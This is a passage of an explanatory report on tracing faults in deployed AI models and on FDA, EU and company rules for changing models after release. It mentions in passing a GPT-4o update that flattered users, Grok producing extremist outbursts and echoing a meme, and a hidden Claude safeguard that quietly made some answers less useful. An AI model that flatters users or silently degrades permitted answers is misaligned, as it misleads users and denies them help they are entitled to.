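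An engineer who read only Grok's official prompt would have missed these lines, because other code added them later. Developers should therefore save the complete text that reaches the model.

xAI said that the fault was separate from the underlying model and that its other Grok services were unaffected. But the company gave no figures from its ablations. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated failures to its training material as well as its instructions, and notes that this one followed an improvement that Musk had announced on July 4. With two changes in a week, timing alone can't settle the cause. xAI's finding that particular lines produced the behaviour is better evidence, though outsiders can't check it.

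Two earlier incidents also involved Grok's prompt. In February 2025, users spotted a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI, which lets users read the prompt, removed the line after they pointed it out. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The prompt is an obvious place to look when a model suddenly raises the same subject in answer to unrelated questions.

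The July outburst also caused a later fault in the new Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the line it added to the prompt instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis. Restoring an old prompt or checkpoint wouldn't have removed the meme from the search results.

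### Where to look first

When complaints rise, a developer should usually check the serving code, settings and prompts before the weights, because those checks are much quicker. Suppose the prompt has a 10% chance of being at fault and takes a day to check, while the weights have a 50% chance and take 20 days. Checking the prompt first takes 19 days on average (1 + 0.9 × 20), compared with 20.5 days for checking the weights first (20 + 0.5 × 1). More generally, the best order starts with the part that has the highest probability of fault per day of checking.

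The cases support roughly this sequence:

1. List every recent change, including routine ones, with its date and the users it reached. Compare the list with when and where complaints rose.
2. Run the failed request through the product and directly through the API. If only the product fails, look at its prompt, settings and code.
3. Compare servers, hardware and software versions, using the same model and request.
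4. Restore old settings and remove prompt lines, checking the complete text that reaches the model.
5. Test the weights with a plain prompt on a server known to work. If the fault remains there and an earlier checkpoint doesn't have it, training is the likely cause.

The list of changes should also include deliberate restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that made some answers about developing advanced AI less useful. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and later decided to make it visible. While it was hidden, users could not distinguish it from a fault.

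OpenAI carried out a similar search in October 2025, after weeks of complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. The team also moved all employees to the public version and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. Tests ruled out two months of prompt changes as the cause. Results were slightly worse on some older hardware, which the team stopped using, and in long conversations that Codex had summarised several times.

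The team also found a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The fault was in the code that selects words, as it was with Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters. A symptom this distinctive can justify checking one part of the system first.

OpenAI found no single large cause, and its search missed at least one bug. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a bug that shipped in Codex on October 1 and was still there after the investigation. The bug changed the settings passed to other programs that Codex ran, but only on some computers and without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026 with steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. This is Fitch's own account, and it doesn't show how many of the earlier complaints the bug caused.

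Both Anthropic cases had three causes, so engineers should keep comparing complaints with their list of changes after each fix, and look for another cause if the complaints don't fall.

Nobody knows how often these investigations trace the fault to the weights, because many incidents are never publicly explained. In May 2026, OpenAI applied a fix less than nine hours after it began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 had become worse, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes the head of Codex as saying that the team had fixed two issues, but OpenAI didn't say what they were. Training is sometimes to blame, as it was for the flattery and the goblins. If a fault first appears with new weights and affects every product that uses them, the developer should test the old checkpoint on the first day.

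## Rules and published policies for changing a model after release

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could change their prompts, settings and weights whenever they chose, and they decided for themselves what to test beforehand. Medical device makers in the United States, by contrast, generally need FDA permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change, so a manufacturer that wanted to retrain every month might have to apply every month.

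A manufacturer can avoid these repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

### What a plan contains

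FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples are retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of camera, and adapting the device to a patient group that previously had little data. The device must keep its original intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

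The protocol covers four matters for each change:

- **Data:** where new examples will come from, who will decide the right answers, and how the manufacturer will keep the test data separate from training. The test data should generally come from different sites.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data, or a date.
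- **Testing:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all chosen in advance.
- **Release:** how updates will reach devices, what users will learn about them, and how the manufacturer will monitor the results.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

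The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters. Each of its changes had looked beneficial separately, but the updated model flattered users.

The guidance is advisory, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. Most changes to the plan also need a new application, as Ballard Spahr (2025) notes in a summary of the reissued guidance.

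### One update, from retraining to release

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original.

FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points. The manufacturer collects new recordings, sets some aside for testing, and retrains the model on the rest. In a test on 1,000 emergencies, the new version detects 895, or 89.5%. The margin of error is 1.9 points, so the true rate is probably at least 87.6%, above the 87% limit. The same 89.5% on 200 emergencies would not be enough, because the true rate could be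 as low as 85.3%.

If false alarms have also fallen by more than chance would explain, the manufacturer can release the update. It revises the device's labelling, tells users about the change and files the test results. Nurses may have complained that the alarm went off too often, but the decision to release depends on the recordings.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version, which keeps small losses from building up over several updates.

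In a second version of the example, the retrained model predicts emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

### When another company changes the model

Change plans suit a model with one task and a measurable error rate. They are harder to apply to language models. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA (2026) asked for advice on the subject in a discussion paper published on August 18.

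Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA recognises these devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods and filters as well as their models. They can also change when another company updates the model they are built on. FDA is considering responses that range from keeping an internal record of the change to requiring authorisation before it takes effect. Covington (2026) adds that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, whoever made the underlying model.

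A manufacturer in this position should stay on one version of the model where the supplier allows it, and regularly rerun its saved test cases even if the supplier hasn't announced an update. For example, Anthropic's serving bugs made Claude's answers worse without any change to the weights.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for common, minor faults, which saved tests often miss and live use soon reveals, but not for rare, dangerous ones, which could harm patients long before monitoring detected them.

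The paper doesn't bind anyone, and FDA has not settled these questions. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

### Changes and incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment adopted on June 29 of that year. According to Cooley, it did so because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* reports that the duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems that serve as safety components in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

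Once the duties apply, each substantial modification to a high-risk system will require a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count, so this rule is similar to FDA's change plans.

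Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Retraining it every quarter as the first assessment described would not be a substantial modification. Using it to decide which employees to dismiss would be one, even if the weights stayed the same. A new line in the system prompt would probably not count if it only corrected a date format, but it might if it made the rankings much less accurate.

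The rule may also discourage improvements. Agent Liability EU quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who objects that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin can remain exempt until someone substantially modifies them. A company with an old system would have a reason to avoid large changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

If a high-risk system stops meeting the requirements, its provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. During an investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure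 the cause. Engineers should therefore save the faulty checkpoint, prompt and settings before they apply a patch.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

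Under the code, a developer has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The 2026 amendment also put the office in charge of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ChatGPT is one such product.

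These deadlines are for reporting, and a developer usually needs to act much sooner. If an assistant misread a prescription and seriously harmed a patient, the developer would have up to 15 days to report it, but under the criteria described earlier it should patch the fault or switch off the feature the same day. Most complaints are not this serious. Misread invoices and goblins would not count as serious incidents, and neither would flattery unless it contributed to serious harm.

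A developer that signs the code must also update its risk assessment if something undermines the reasons for considering a model safe enough. Causes can include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or a near miss. If the developer's own change prompts the update, the developer must finish the updated assessment before releasing the change. A small prompt patch would rarely require an update, but giving a chatbot control of a user's computer might.

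### Preparing restrictions before an incident

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts cybersecurity methods to cases where a released model turns out to be dangerous. It proposes that developers prepare a range of restrictions in advance, watch for problems, apply the restrictions when necessary, and then repair the model and learn from the incident.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* builds on this proposal.

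 This 2024 paper lists the restrictions, which a developer can combine:

- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing a capability or feature
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down.

The developer also needs continuous logs and thresholds for applying each restriction. If the bookkeeper's assistant started paying invoices twice, for example, the developer could switch off payments and leave the rest running. This works only if engineers have built a separate switch for payments and someone on duty has the authority to use it.

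O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. They also recommend a dedicated response team, and agreements that let the developer restrict a model that other companies' products depend on. Without such an agreement, a developer may hesitate to shut down a model that a hospital uses. They acknowledge that restrictions can hurt the company that imposes them, which gives it a reason to delay.

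Some later policies formalize parts of this approach. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new review when a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes the earlier review out of date. Both policies focus on catastrophic harm, so they probably would not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update.

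### Permission to train on conversations

A developer may be free to change a model but not to train it on the conversation that revealed the fault. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, training on personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent. A developer can also rely on its legitimate interests unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them, but those people can then object. Health data and other sensitive information need stronger grounds, such as explicit consent.

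US regulators have acted against companies that kept or used such data improperly. In 2023 they alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, even when parents asked it to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using certain recordings to train its algorithms. A developer that trains without permission can lose the model as well as the data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

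Companies' own policies also add limits. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and 30 days if they didn't. The change didn't apply to business customers.

Such limits make a training batch less representative. If the bookkeeper in Leeds uses a business account that excludes training, the developer can still patch the prompt, but it may have to invent invoices for the next batch. The developer should also record the permission that applies to each example. If someone later withdraws consent, engineers can remove that person's conversations from future batches, but this doesn't undo their effect on existing weights.

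### How the documents compare

| | FDA change plan | EU high-risk rules | EU code of practice | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency fixes | No special route for changes outside the plan | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall immediately | Report within 2 to 15 days | Apply restrictions prepared in advance |
| Evidence before a change | Tests and pass marks that FDA has authorised | New assessment for a substantial modification | New risk assessment if the change undermines the old one | Thresholds for each restriction |
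| Rollback | Suggests criteria or a plan where applicable | Not required by name | Restrict or withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable | Restrictions up to a full shutdown |
| Notice to users | Updated labelling and a description of changes | Warn the organisations that use the system | Public summary where needed to reduce risk | Agree on possible restrictions beforehand |
| Records | Changes and failed tests, for the device's expected life and at least two years | Technical documents for ten years, logs for at least six months | Incident records for at least five years | Continuous logs |

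None of these documents specifies how many user reports justify a change. They also give little detail on rollback, although it was the main remedy for the flattering version of GPT-4o. The FDA mentions it only in a list of questions a manufacturer might answer.

### Whether approval makes fixes safer or just slower

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), written by an international group of medical device regulators, acknowledges that traditional reviews can hold up important software updates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents companies that would have to follow the rules, but delay does have a cost. In the earlier prescription example, where a fault caused £20,000 of harm a day,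 a 90-day review would allow £1.8 million of harm, while releasing the patch to everyone at once had an expected cost of £5,000.

Unreviewed fixes can also do great harm, as CrowdStrike's update did. But a short canary release would probably have caught that fault, so the case strongly supports testing every fix and gives much less support for making a developer wait months for a regulator.

Besides releasing a patch or waiting for approval, a developer can often switch off the faulty feature or restore an earlier version while a regulator reviews the repair. Under the FDA's separate guidance on software changes, a fix that only returns a device to its authorised specifications usually doesn't need a new application. Prior approval is easiest to justify for changes that add abilities or uses, because users lose little safety while they wait.

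Change plans reduce the delay only for faults that the manufacturer expected. IMDRF notes that the work of preparing a plan can postpone a device's launch, and suggests submitting the plan with the first later change instead. Some countries don't accept such plans.

Regulators also rely heavily on the manufacturer after authorising a plan. FDA doesn't intend to review each update that follows the plan, so a weak test in the plan could repeatedly let through bad versions. A developer outside medicine could still use the same approach for emergency patches by deciding in advance which parts engineers may change, which tests a patch must pass, and who can approve it at night.

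### What is known about compliance and results

According to IntuitionLabs, at least 53 devices had authorised change plans by late 2024, up from about 35 in mid-2024. These figures don't show how many updates manufacturers have made under the plans or whether patients benefited.

Evidence from Europe is even scarcer. The high-risk duties haven't begun, so companies have no record of complying with them, and the incident reports that developers send to the AI Office are generally confidential. Voluntary promises don't prove results either, as Anthropic's second round of quality problems showed.

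A useful study would compare similar devices with and without change plans, measuring how long each manufacturer took to fix a confirmed fault and how often its updates caused new ones. Manufacturers that apply for plans may already be better at testing, which could bias the comparison. Researchers could reduce this bias by also comparing each manufacturer's updates before and after it had a plan.
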